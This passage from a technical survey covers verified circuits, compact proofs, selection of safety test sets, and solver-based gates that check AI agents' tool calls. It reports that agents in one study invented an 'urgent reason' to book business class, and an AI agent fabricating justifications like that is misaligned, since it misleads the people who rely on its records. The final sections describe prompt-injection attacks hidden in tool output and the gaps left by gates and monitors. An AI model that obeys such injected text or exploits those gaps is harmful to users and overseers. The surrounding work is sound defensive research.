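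### Circuit sizes, proof rates and run times

The experiments used the verifier α,β-CROWN on four small networks. Three classify images, and the fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. Each circuit had to match its network on small regions around three inputs, with all other components patched to zero. The sampling method checked only the three inputs themselves. The table gives mean circuit sizes and the share of sampled circuits that the verifier then proved robust.

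| Network | Components | ε | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits robust | Proved circuit | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, residual | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits, fully connected | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet, convolutional | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

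Sampling took less than a second per circuit. Between half and nine-tenths of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region, and provable circuits needed at most about three more components on average. The failure rates exclude the 1% to 5% of cases where the check of the sampled circuit timed out.

For the image classifiers, the tolerance was 2 or 5 points and applied only to the correct label's score, so a circuit could pass and still choose a different label. When the researchers instead required digit circuits to keep half of the correct label's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. Those averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the proved circuits.

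The regions are also very small. On the digit network, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the size of the proved circuits from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so the larger circuits barely simplify the network. Each circuit explains the network's behaviour near three images of a digit, and three other images may need a different circuit.

Results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching passed, and producing a proved circuit took 3 to 90 minutes. This property is weak when the region is small, because the components outside the circuit stay close to their true values. At ε = 0 they keep exactly those values, so even an empty circuit passes. The proved digit circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. On the photograph network, with a strict tolerance of 0.1, the proved circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters.

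### Transformers rebuilt for a solver

None of these four networks is a transformer. In a transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on the others. An attention head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and multiplies them to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head multiplies each weight by a value vector computed from the corresponding token. In both multiplications, both factors depend on the input. For instance, if q = 2x and k = 3x for an input x, the score is 6x². A MILP can't describe this curve exactly, because it has only a finite set of linear constraints and switches.

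Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changes the model until a linear solver can handle the circuit:

- Sparsemax replaces softmax. It consists of straight pieces and sets many weights to exactly zero, but the products remain.
- LeakyReLU, which has two straight pieces, replaces the curved activation function GELU.
- Fixed scaling replaces layer normalisation, much as batch normalisation did in the competition's vision transformers.
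- A short program replaces the query-key scores of the attention heads in the circuit. It sets the weights from the tokens' identities and positions, so for any given prompt they are constants and the head is linear.

Somani first tested a model with about 8,000 parameters on choosing a single or double closing quotation mark and on choosing a square or curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The solver proved that the circuits agree with a reference program on every input and ignore irrelevant changes to the text. It also proved that every connection is necessary for at least one input, and that no change of up to 0.01 in any entry of the final internal vector alters the choice.

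The larger model is the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. Somani first looked for circuits in the trained model. The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A second, selected on more prompts, was wrong on 1 of 256. The third was right on all 512 new prompts but kept all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, the last attempt found a circuit with 17 connections that was wrong on 1 of 512 prompts.

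Somani then built a circuit by installing programs in two of the heads that the quotation-mark circuit used. Retraining the whole model restored its behaviour, but the model could then do the task without the programs. The original model could already do most of the task without those two heads, getting 1,256 of 1,280 choices right when they were removed. In the final version, Somani froze all other parameters and trained only the weights inside the program heads, so that training could not create a new way to bypass them.

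The resulting circuit has three connections. It runs from the token embeddings through the first feed-forward layer and one program head to the output. Somani proved all four properties for 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The robustness check needs only one inequality per prompt:

lead of the chosen mark > ε·(|d₁| + |d₂| + …)

Here d is the difference between the output weights of the two quotation marks. The smallest change that could flip any of the choices was 0.01515, above the required 0.01.

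The changes made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. An ordinary model trained in the same way had a perplexity of 23.0 on web text (lower is better). Perplexity rose to 24.7 after the changes to attention, activation and normalisation, and to 25.6 with the program heads, about 11% above the ordinary model.

For a fixed prompt, the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic and the solver has nothing to search, so running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would also have shown that it agrees with the reference program on them. Only the robustness proof covers infinitely many cases, and these are changes to an internal vector just before the output, which need not correspond to any change in the prompt. The solver also found an input outside the 1,280 prompts on which the circuit fails. Because the backup route is still there, the proof does not show that the full model depends on this circuit.

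### Compact proofs of a model's accuracy

Understanding a mechanism inside a model can also shorten a proof about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. They wrote programs that compute a valid bound directly from a model's weights, without a general-purpose solver, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

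| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect. Because attention computes a weighted average, the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences made from that sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one other. Checking only these simpler sequences reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage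 points.

Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the shorter proofs also treat them all alike and assume that the most harmful one is present. This saves work but loosens the bound, because the worst cases for different parts of the model may never occur together.

The averaging trick recovers some of the precision lost when a proof bounds the parts of a sum separately. Suppose we need a lower bound for f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can consider only two variables at a time. Let f = 10y and g = z − 10y, with y and z between 0 and 1. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −10, and so a bound of −10, because the two minima occur at different values of y. The trick moves the average of g over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first part. The two minima are then 0.5 and −0.5, which give the correct bound of 0. In the transformers, the trick doubled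 the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

The bounds also depend on how accurate the explanation is. Some proofs approximate the table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs could guarantee higher accuracy for models whose real tables were closer to this pattern.

Errors that the explanation does not account for are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. The score table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the errors were small, but they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude too large, so the accuracy bound became trivial. In a deep model, such errors could build up over many layers, and researchers would also need a detailed explanation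 of every important part.

Two later papers add ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. It finds that the model's 512 neurons approximate an integral, each contributing a rectangle under a curve. A limit on the curve's slope then gives a bound on the error, so the model doesn't have to be run on every input. The proved bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Most of the difference is because the proof doesn't account for rectangles that are too large offsetting neighbouring ones that are too small.

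In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof, based on an explanation of how the networks work, took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running a network on every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of those lacked a structure that the explanation assumed.

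An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time. Its proponents had supported it with patching-style interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from those interventions on a network where the explanation could not be true. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. A poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations produced by other methods.

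### Incomplete checkers and sampled circuits

If a verifier is incomplete or a query times out, the search can keep the component being tested, just as the deletion algorithm keeps a feature. The final circuit is still proved robust but may be larger than necessary.

A circuit found by sampling comes with no guarantee beyond the samples, but a user can verify it afterwards. This takes one query for the finished circuit instead of one for each component. In the experiments by Hadad and colleagues, that single query would have been enough in 10% to 47% of the input-robustness cases. If the query returns a counterexample, the user can add that input to the samples and search again.

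When even one such query is too expensive, a statistical method can show whether the circuit depends on the choice of examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a discovery algorithm many times, each time deleting a random part of the dataset. They keep a component if more than a share τ of the runs include it, exclude it if more than τ leave it out, and otherwise make no claim about it. If each run deletes an example with probability p, a decided component stays in or out, at a chosen level of confidence, after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

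r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, the result holds for any five edits. The method works with GPT-2 small and image models, and its circuits were up to 80% smaller than those of the underlying algorithms. But a stable circuit is not necessarily faithful, because an algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would also pass this test.

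Researchers can already find circuits in much larger models if they do not require proof. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal values and used regression to predict each component from a few earlier ones, which avoids a separate intervention for every connection. They applied this to models with up to 9 billion parameters, about 33,000 times as many as the largest network for which Hadad and colleagues proved circuits. Their method identifies which components depend on which others, but does not guarantee that the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

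## Choosing tests and rules under constraints

Running every available safety test on every new model is expensive, so evaluators often choose a smaller set. An exact solver can choose this set, or the rules of a model simple enough for people to read. Both tasks use one yes/no variable per candidate test or rule, much like the program that chose synonyms for a text classifier.

### A test set as an integer program

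Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to build safety benchmarks that developers can renew as models change. They start from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and use existing automated methods to write many test prompts for each. They run the prompts on four small "development" models. The selection problem is to choose n prompts that elicit harmful answers from these models as often as possible, while covering at least a share α of the requests.

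Let x_j be 1 if the benchmark includes prompt j, let s_j be the number of development models that fail on it, and let y_g be 1 if request g counts as covered. The integer program is:

- Maximise the sum of s_j·x_j over all prompts.
- The sum of all x_j equals n.
- For each request g, y_g is at most the sum of x_j over the prompts written for g.
- The sum of all y_g is at least 200α.

A team that wants at least ten tests for each type of harm can add one constraint per type, requiring the x_j of that type to sum to at least 10.

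Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues use simple selection rules instead of a solver. One rule takes the best prompt for each request, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring prompts left. If every request must be covered (α = 1), this rule gives the exact optimum for the development models. Any permitted set contains at least one prompt per request, and swapping it for that request's best prompt can't lower the total. No other choice for the remaining places can score higher than the best prompts left. This simple rule is enough because each prompt belongs to one request and adds the same amount to the total whatever else is in the set.

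The table shows how the selected benchmarks performed on ten other models. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their failure rates don't overlap.

| Selection rule | Mean failure rate | Requests covered | Model pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
| Highest scores | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Best per request, then highest scores | 80.3% | 100% | 75.6% |
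| Requests in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |

Full coverage lowered the failure rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The optimality argument doesn't extend to these ten models, since the rules used only the four development models' results. Prompts that almost every model fails do little to distinguish between models, so a team that wants to rank models would need a different objective.

### When tests overlap

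The choice becomes harder when one test can cover several items, such as a type of harm and a language. Suppose test A covers items {1, 2, 3, 4}, B covers {1, 2, 5} and C covers {3, 4, 6}, and the budget allows two tests. The program maximises y₁ + … + y₆ subject to:

- x_A + x_B + x_C ≤ 2
- y₁ and y₂ are each at most x_A + x_B
- y₃ and y₄ are each at most x_A + x_C
- y₅ ≤ x_B and y₆ ≤ x_C

A greedy method repeatedly adds the test that covers the most new items. It takes A, which covers four items, and then B or C, either of which brings the total to five. The optimum is B and C, which cover all six. If the team had required full coverage, the greedy method would have failed to find a permitted set even though one exists.

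Problems of this kind are NP-hard, but greedy selection comes with a guarantee. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, showed that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. The only constraint must be a limit on the number of picks, and the objective must meet three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers it.
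- It is submodular, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing that small set.

To prove the bound, let K be the number of picks and OPT the value of the best set. At any stage, adding all K items of the best set would bring the greedy set's value to at least OPT. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so one of them closes at least 1/K of the remaining distance to OPT, and the greedy pick gains at least as much. After K picks, the remaining distance is therefore at most (1 − 1/K)^K·OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

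For two picks, this guarantees 75% of the optimum, or 4.5 items in the example, where the greedy method covered five. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) proved that no algorithm with a similarly small number of computations can guarantee more. They also analysed a slower method that tries every possible first pick and completes each one greedily. In the example, starting from B leads to C, which gives the optimum.

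Setting a separate quota for each category of test weakens the guarantee for greedy selection to half the optimum. Suppose a team must choose one test from each of two categories. The first category has a test for item 1 and a test for item 2, while the second has only a test for item 1. A greedy method may start with the first category's test for item 1 and end up covering one item instead of two.

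### Fifty behaviours out of 278

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, compared ten ways to choose 50 of 278 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, keeping each category's share the same. They represented every behaviour as a vector and measured its similarity to the closest selected behaviour. Mean coverage is the average of these similarities over all 278 behaviours, and worst-case coverage is the lowest. These are six of the ten methods:

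| Method | Mean coverage | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integer program | 0.631 | 0.236 |
| k-medoids (clustering) | 0.630 | 0.219 |
| Greedy | 0.629 | 0.246 |
| k-center | 0.571 | 0.261 |
| Determinantal point process (favours diversity) | 0.566 | 0.257 |
| Random | 0.566 | 0.227 |

Greedy selection had better worst-case coverage than the exact optimum, which can happen because the solver maximised only the mean. To optimise the worst case, it could have maximised a number t, with the constraint that every behaviour has a similarity of at least t to some selected behaviour. The optimal t must be at least 0.261, because k-center found a set that achieves it. The solver could also have maximised the mean while requiring a worst case of at least 0.246. The greedy set meets that requirement with a mean of 0.629, so the optimal mean would have been at least that high.

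The greedy set's mean coverage was within about 0.3% of the optimum, far closer than any general guarantee ensures. The researchers used the greedy method in their own work because the exact program took much more computation, but they needed the exact result to know how little coverage they were losing.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a useful test set. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Nian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of objective, called facility location, to choose the questions used to automatically tune a language model's instructions. Instructions tuned on those questions averaged 64.6% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 66.0% for random questions and 67.6% for the questions on which the model expressed the least confidence. An exact solver would not have helped, because the problem was the objective.

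Two other comparisons found that random choice is hard to beat by much. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), facility location predicted the results of unselected tests much better than random choice when one test was selected, but on the same collection of benchmarks its lead was no longer significant when five were selected. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reduced six benchmarks to a fifth of their size. A method that first ran a few models and used their results to pick a good random subset had the lowest error on five of the six, ahead of facility location and three other methods that used only the content of the tests.

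### Keeping the constraints without the proof

Few published safety evaluations use an exact solver to choose their tests. Heuristics are more common, and some still guarantee that the constraints hold. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a small version with 80 of its 350 tasks. This version must contain ten tasks from each of eight language groups, and each group's ten must include two, three, three and two tasks from the four difficulty levels. Each step of the heuristic search swaps a selected task for an unselected one from the same group and level, so the quotas hold whenever the search stops.

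Anyone can check these quotas by counting, but showing how close the selection is to the best one requires a bound on what any permitted selection could achieve. A safety team may care more about meeting the constraints than about reaching the optimum. It may accept a slightly worse set as long as that set covers every type of harm.

Simple swaps work because each task belongs to exactly one group and level. When requirements overlap, as in the six-item example, even finding a permitted set can be NP-hard, and a heuristic may fail to find one.

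### Rule lists that come with a proof

A team can also choose the parts of a model in this way. A rule list is a series of "if, then" rules in which the first rule that applies decides the answer. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, a branch-and-bound program that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years:

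- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS minimises

share of training records misclassified + λ·(number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the records.

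The program builds lists from the top down. Once a rule applies to a person, later rules can't change that person's prediction, so adding rules can't remove the errors of the first few. Those errors, plus λ for each rule so far, give a lower bound for every way of completing the list. CORELS tightens this bound by counting errors that no list can avoid. If 50 people have identical features and 30 of them reoffended, every list misclassifies at least 20.

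On records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, with 122 candidate conditions, CORELS found the best rule list in about a second and proved it optimal in about a minute. It evaluated about 28 million partial lists, while there are about 5 × 10^20 possible lists of up to ten rules. Without the bound based on identical records, the search reached its memory limit after more than two hours without finishing.

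The lists were right for 66.5% of people in the test data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that requires answers to more than 130 questions. The difference is well within the variation between test sets. Random forests, support vector machines and a greedy tree-building method did about as well, so exact optimisation brought no clear gain in accuracy on this problem. The proof showed that no other list built from these conditions has a better training score. Finding a better list would require changing the conditions, the objective or the type of model.

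An optimal rule list can also be unfair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how someone could misuse the method by generating many good rule lists and choosing one that makes an unfair opaque model look fair.

### What remains after stopping early

Angelino and colleagues also timed CORELS on 29,595 police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon. The program had 46 candidate conditions.

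| λ | Rules in the optimal list | Time to find it | Time to prove it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 s | 0.61 s |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 s | 70 s |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 s | 1,600 s |

Proving that the list was the best one took most of the time. With λ = 0.01, a user who had stopped the search after one second would already have had that list, but would not have known it was the best.

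The optimality gap is the most that further search could improve the score. If the best list so far scores 0.34 and no unexplored list can score below 0.32, the best possible score is at most 0.02 lower. This bound holds even if the user stops the search there.

A gap is specific to the problem being solved, while the 63% guarantee for greedy selection covers the worst case. A gap can also be calculated for a greedy result. In the example with six items, no selection can cover more than six, so the greedy result of five is at most one short of the optimum. For larger problems, the linear relaxation of an integer program can supply a similar bound without a full search.

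### Decision trees in 2026

A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions it asks about any record. With 500 yes/no features, the number of possible paths grows from about 500,000 at depth 2 to about 41 billion at depth 4.

Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, compared STreeD, an exact program, with their own method on five datasets with 10,459 to 786,363 records and 230 to 758 yes/no features. They gave each run 600 seconds. STreeD searched all the features. Their method searches only 20 at a time, keeps those that the best tree so far uses, and replaces the others with new candidates.

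| Depth | All features, median time | 20 features at a time, median time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 3 | 98 s | 13 s |
| 4 | time limit | 18 s |
| 5 | no tree | 42 s |
| 6 | no tree | 95 s |
| 7 | no tree | 224 s |

Using fewer features also makes many records identical, so the program can merge each identical group into one weighted record. Merging doesn't change which tree is best for those features, and on its own it made STreeD up to 121 times faster.

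When its inner search finishes, the faster method guarantees only that the tree is optimal for the 20 features it considered. A tree that uses other features may be better. At depths 2 to 4, the faster method's training accuracy was on average only 0.06 percentage points below that of the full search. At depths 5 to 7, there was no certified optimum for comparison. Accuracy on new data peaked at depth 3, 4 or 5, depending on the dataset, so deeper trees were often unnecessary.

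Vidal and Ferry report that optimal trees have beaten greedy ones by a few percentage points on new data in several studies, but that single trees of either kind rarely compete with large ensembles on complex tasks. They also describe integer programs that jointly choose a simple classifier and a rule for when to hand a case to a person. Here too, the proof of optimality covers only the types of model the program can choose from.

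## Checking an AI agent's actions and the software around it

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like look up an order, issue a refund or book a flight. Verifiers that work on a network's weights can't handle the models behind today's agents. A gate, which is a program between the agent and its tools, avoids this problem by checking only the proposed call, such as "refund 80 dollars on order 31", against written rules before the tool runs. The work this check takes doesn't depend on the size of the model.

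### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a shop has the rule "a refund needs a prior identity check and must not exceed the order value". The first half concerns the order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express it, because it adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". One of them is W, or "weak until": "p W q" means that p holds until q happens, or forever if q never happens. For every customer c and order o, the first half becomes

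¬refund(c, o) W verified(c)

The second half is arithmetic. If r is the amount of the refund and V is the value of the order, it becomes

r ≤ V

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 80 on an order worth 100, and the log contains a successful identity check for the customer. Both formulas hold, so the gate allows the call. If the log contained only a check for another customer, the first formula would fail and the gate would block the call.

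This verdict needs no search. Once the customer, the order and the amount are known, the gate puts them into the formulas and evaluates the result. A solver becomes useful when something is still unknown. Before using the gate, for instance, the shop might want to know whether two permitted refunds on the same order could add up to more than its value. The solver then looks for numbers that satisfy

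r₁ ≤ 100, r₂ ≤ 100 and r₁ + r₂ > 100

It might return r₁ = 60 and r₂ = 80. The formula is a fair reading of the sentence, but the limit could apply to the total refunded instead of to each refund. If the shop means the total, the rule should be T + r ≤ V, where T is the amount already refunded. The query then has no solution, because r₁ + r₂ ≤ 100 contradicts r₁ + r₂ > 100. The new rule also works for any number of refunds, if the gate updates T before checking the next call.

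A solver can also suggest a correction. If the agent has already refunded 60, the new rule blocks a further refund of 80, and the solver can calculate that the agent may still refund at most 40.

### Looking several calls ahead

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a gate that uses both LTL and an SMT solver. Their main example is a manual for booking business trips. An agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for less than 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. In LTL, the rule about short flights is

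G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y))

Here G means "from now on", and x and y are the two cities. The formula applies to each pair of cities separately, so a short distance on one route doesn't rule out flights on another.

An agent could obey all these rules by checking the distance and then stopping. MENTOR therefore adds a duty to book successfully, written with the operator F ("eventually"), and blocks the agent from finishing until a booking is confirmed.

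MENTOR converts the LTL formulas into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. An algorithm analyzes the graph in advance and marks the calls after which a violation is unavoidable, so the gate can block a call before any rule is broken. Suppose a shop must refund the postage on every returned order, but shipping a replacement closes the order to refunds. If the agent shipped the replacement first, it could not finish without breaking the refund rule. The same algorithm marks the calls that bring a duty closer to completion, and MENTOR recommends these to the agent.

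MENTOR passes the rules about a call's arguments to Z3, an SMT solver that handles text and whole numbers here. It evaluates a concrete call directly, as in the refund example, and uses Z3 to check whether several restrictions can hold at once and to find permitted values. In the travel example, Toronto to Chicago is 700 km, so the agent may fly, but MENTOR blocks a business-class ticket because no urgent reason is on record.

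In tests on three benchmarks covering eight domains, small open models with MENTOR followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it. Building the gate takes many calls to language models, but it is done only once per manual, so the average number of these calls per task falls as agents reuse the gate.

### LeanGuard: a proved gate with no solver

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their rules in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Their gate, LeanGuard, reaches each verdict by running the compiled rules, without a solver. It allows a call only if

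- at least one rule permits this kind of call,
- every requirement that applies is met,
- no prohibition applies, and
- no rule ran into missing or malformed data.

The last condition stops missing data from letting a call through. If the rule is "the account is not flagged for fraud" and the fraud database is down, a carelessly written program finds no flag and allows the call, while LeanGuard blocks it.

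Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history of events, LeanGuard's verdict matches what the rules mean in temporal logic. Lean checked this proof once, when they built the gate, so it adds no time to individual calls. The proof excludes bugs in how LeanGuard evaluates the rules, but it can't show that the rules are the right ones.

They tested the gate with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Its policies became 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. The second, DTap, tests whether attackers can misuse an agent, either by instructing it directly or by hiding instructions in what its tools return. The table gives averages over the five models.

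| Measure | No gate | Gate, refusal only | Gate with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: episodes flagged by an AI judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | – | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | – | 5.9% |
| DTap: hidden attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | – | 3.8% |

On τ²-bench, agents without a gate made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 episodes. With the gate, no forbidden call ran. Task completion fell by 3.8 percentage points when the agent learned only that the gate had refused a call, and by 1.8 points when it also learned which rule it had broken. The smaller drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the true loss could still be more than four points.

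Across the two versions of the gate, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, and about 14% of these stops were mistakes under the benchmark's own policy. Of these, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the original policy, and 72 failed because of faults in the program that supplies facts to the gate. Many of the other stops made little difference to safety. For example, 551 calls were invalid, mostly because phone-company agents tried to use tools that belong to the customer.

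The DTap results look much better for security and much worse for usefulness because the researchers gave the gate permission to read data but not to change it. It therefore refused legitimate bookings and payments along with fraudulent ones. The phone-company tasks are a fairer test of the gate, since the harmless ones rarely require changes. There the completion rate was 75.1% without the gate and 75.3% with it, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall figure of 5.9% doesn't show how well LeanGuard would separate good changes from bad ones.

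Agents later met the missing requirement and completed only 9.1% of refused actions when given reasons for the refusal, compared with 5.5% without reasons. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search that looks for a small change to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the changed call. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of their arguments, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund back to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search only after the experiments ended, so no agent has used it yet.

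### Errors in translating the policy

A gate gives exact answers about its formulas. If a formula misstates the policy, the gate will enforce the mistake every time.

MENTOR uses three language models to reduce such errors. The first translates the manual into formulas. The second writes example sequences of calls and labels each as compliant or not, and a conventional program reports where the formulas and the labels disagree. The third resolves the remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that final agreement between the formulas and the labels doesn't prove that the formulas capture every rule, and that even human experts find this kind of translation difficult.

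The same group used a solver to compare two translations in a system for building tests of agents, which Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, describe. A language model writes a list of checks for each task, such as "the agent must look in the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker". Separately, a language model writes a description of which calls the manual permits in each situation. An SMT solver then searches for two kinds of disagreement, up to a fixed number of calls:

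- a sequence that passes all the checks but violates the description
- a sequence that fits the description but fails exactly one check

In the refund example, one translation might limit each refund and the other the total. The solver would then find a sequence that only the first accepts, such as a refund of 60 followed by one of 80. The solver can't determine which translation is right, so the system uses the sequence to revise them and asks a person only if that fails. With this method, the researchers produced 285 tasks in six domains from manuals, the longest over 50 pages. But the solver can't detect a misreading that both translations share, which is a real risk when language models write both from the same text.

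Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in its Bedrock service in August 2025, apply a solver to a chatbot's statements instead of its tool calls. A language model first turns a policy document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can edit and test. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into logic. If their translations differ too much, the service reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise, the solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or could be true or false depending on unstated facts. For example, "You can have a refund" falls into the last group if the conversation doesn't establish whether the customer has passed the identity check.

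Amazon advertises up to 99% accuracy for these checks. Even at 99%, if errors were independent, a process with 100 checks would produce at least one wrong verdict about 63% of the time.

There are few published measurements of translation errors in gates for tool calls. LeanGuard's rules also began as drafts by a language model, which people then corrected by hand, but Sankar and colleagues do not report how many drafts were wrong. Errors that make a rule too loose are harder to count than those that make it too strict, because the gate does not block the call. To look for them, the researchers examined 88 episodes that an AI judge had flagged although LeanGuard had allowed every call. In some, the agent had broken a requirement that was missing from the Lean rules. In others, the judge was wrong. For instance, it had flagged 18 activations of phone roaming even though the customer's line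 was abroad and the policy allowed them.

### Reading the facts

Even a correct formula can give a wrong result if its inputs are wrong, so LeanGuard takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log, never from text that a tool returns. In one example, an attacker hides a note in a tool's output telling the agent to charge the price difference for an exchange to the attacker's gift card. The agent proposes the call, but LeanGuard blocks it because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.

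Databases don't contain every fact that a policy mentions. MENTOR's travel manual requires an "urgent reason" for business class, and agents in the experiments often invented one. MENTOR uses a language model to turn the task and the tools' written outputs into facts for the formulas, so an error by that model can lead to a wrong verdict even if Z3 checks the formulas correctly. LeanGuard has a similar gap with customer consent. In its experiments, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

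The gate also has to intercept every call that matters and determine what the call will do. A refund tool has a few arguments with clear effects, but a general command line can delete files, send data or start other programs. LeanGuard can't determine the effect of such commands, so it blocks them. About 13% of the calls it stopped during DTap attacks used such tools. Blocking these commands would make the gate useless for most programming agents, which do much of their work on a command line.

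### Harms that no rule mentions

An agent can cause some kinds of harm without calling a tool. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks carried out through the agent's reply text succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. In the medical tasks, five types of direct attack still had success rates between 21% and 37%. These included manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, which an agent can do by giving bad advice.

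A series of permitted calls can also produce a result nobody wanted. The refund rule doesn't stop an agent from refunding every order in full to customers who never asked. The shop could add a rule against that, but only after somebody had thought of it. The guarantee covers the gate and the calls that pass through it, not the model's intentions or judgement. A model that never breaks a rule while the gate is in place might break one if the gate were removed.

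### Proofs that a language model writes

Gates, databases and the programs that read files for an agent are ordinary software, and a bug in any of them can undo the protection the rules provide. Software can be proved correct too, but this used to take years of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years.

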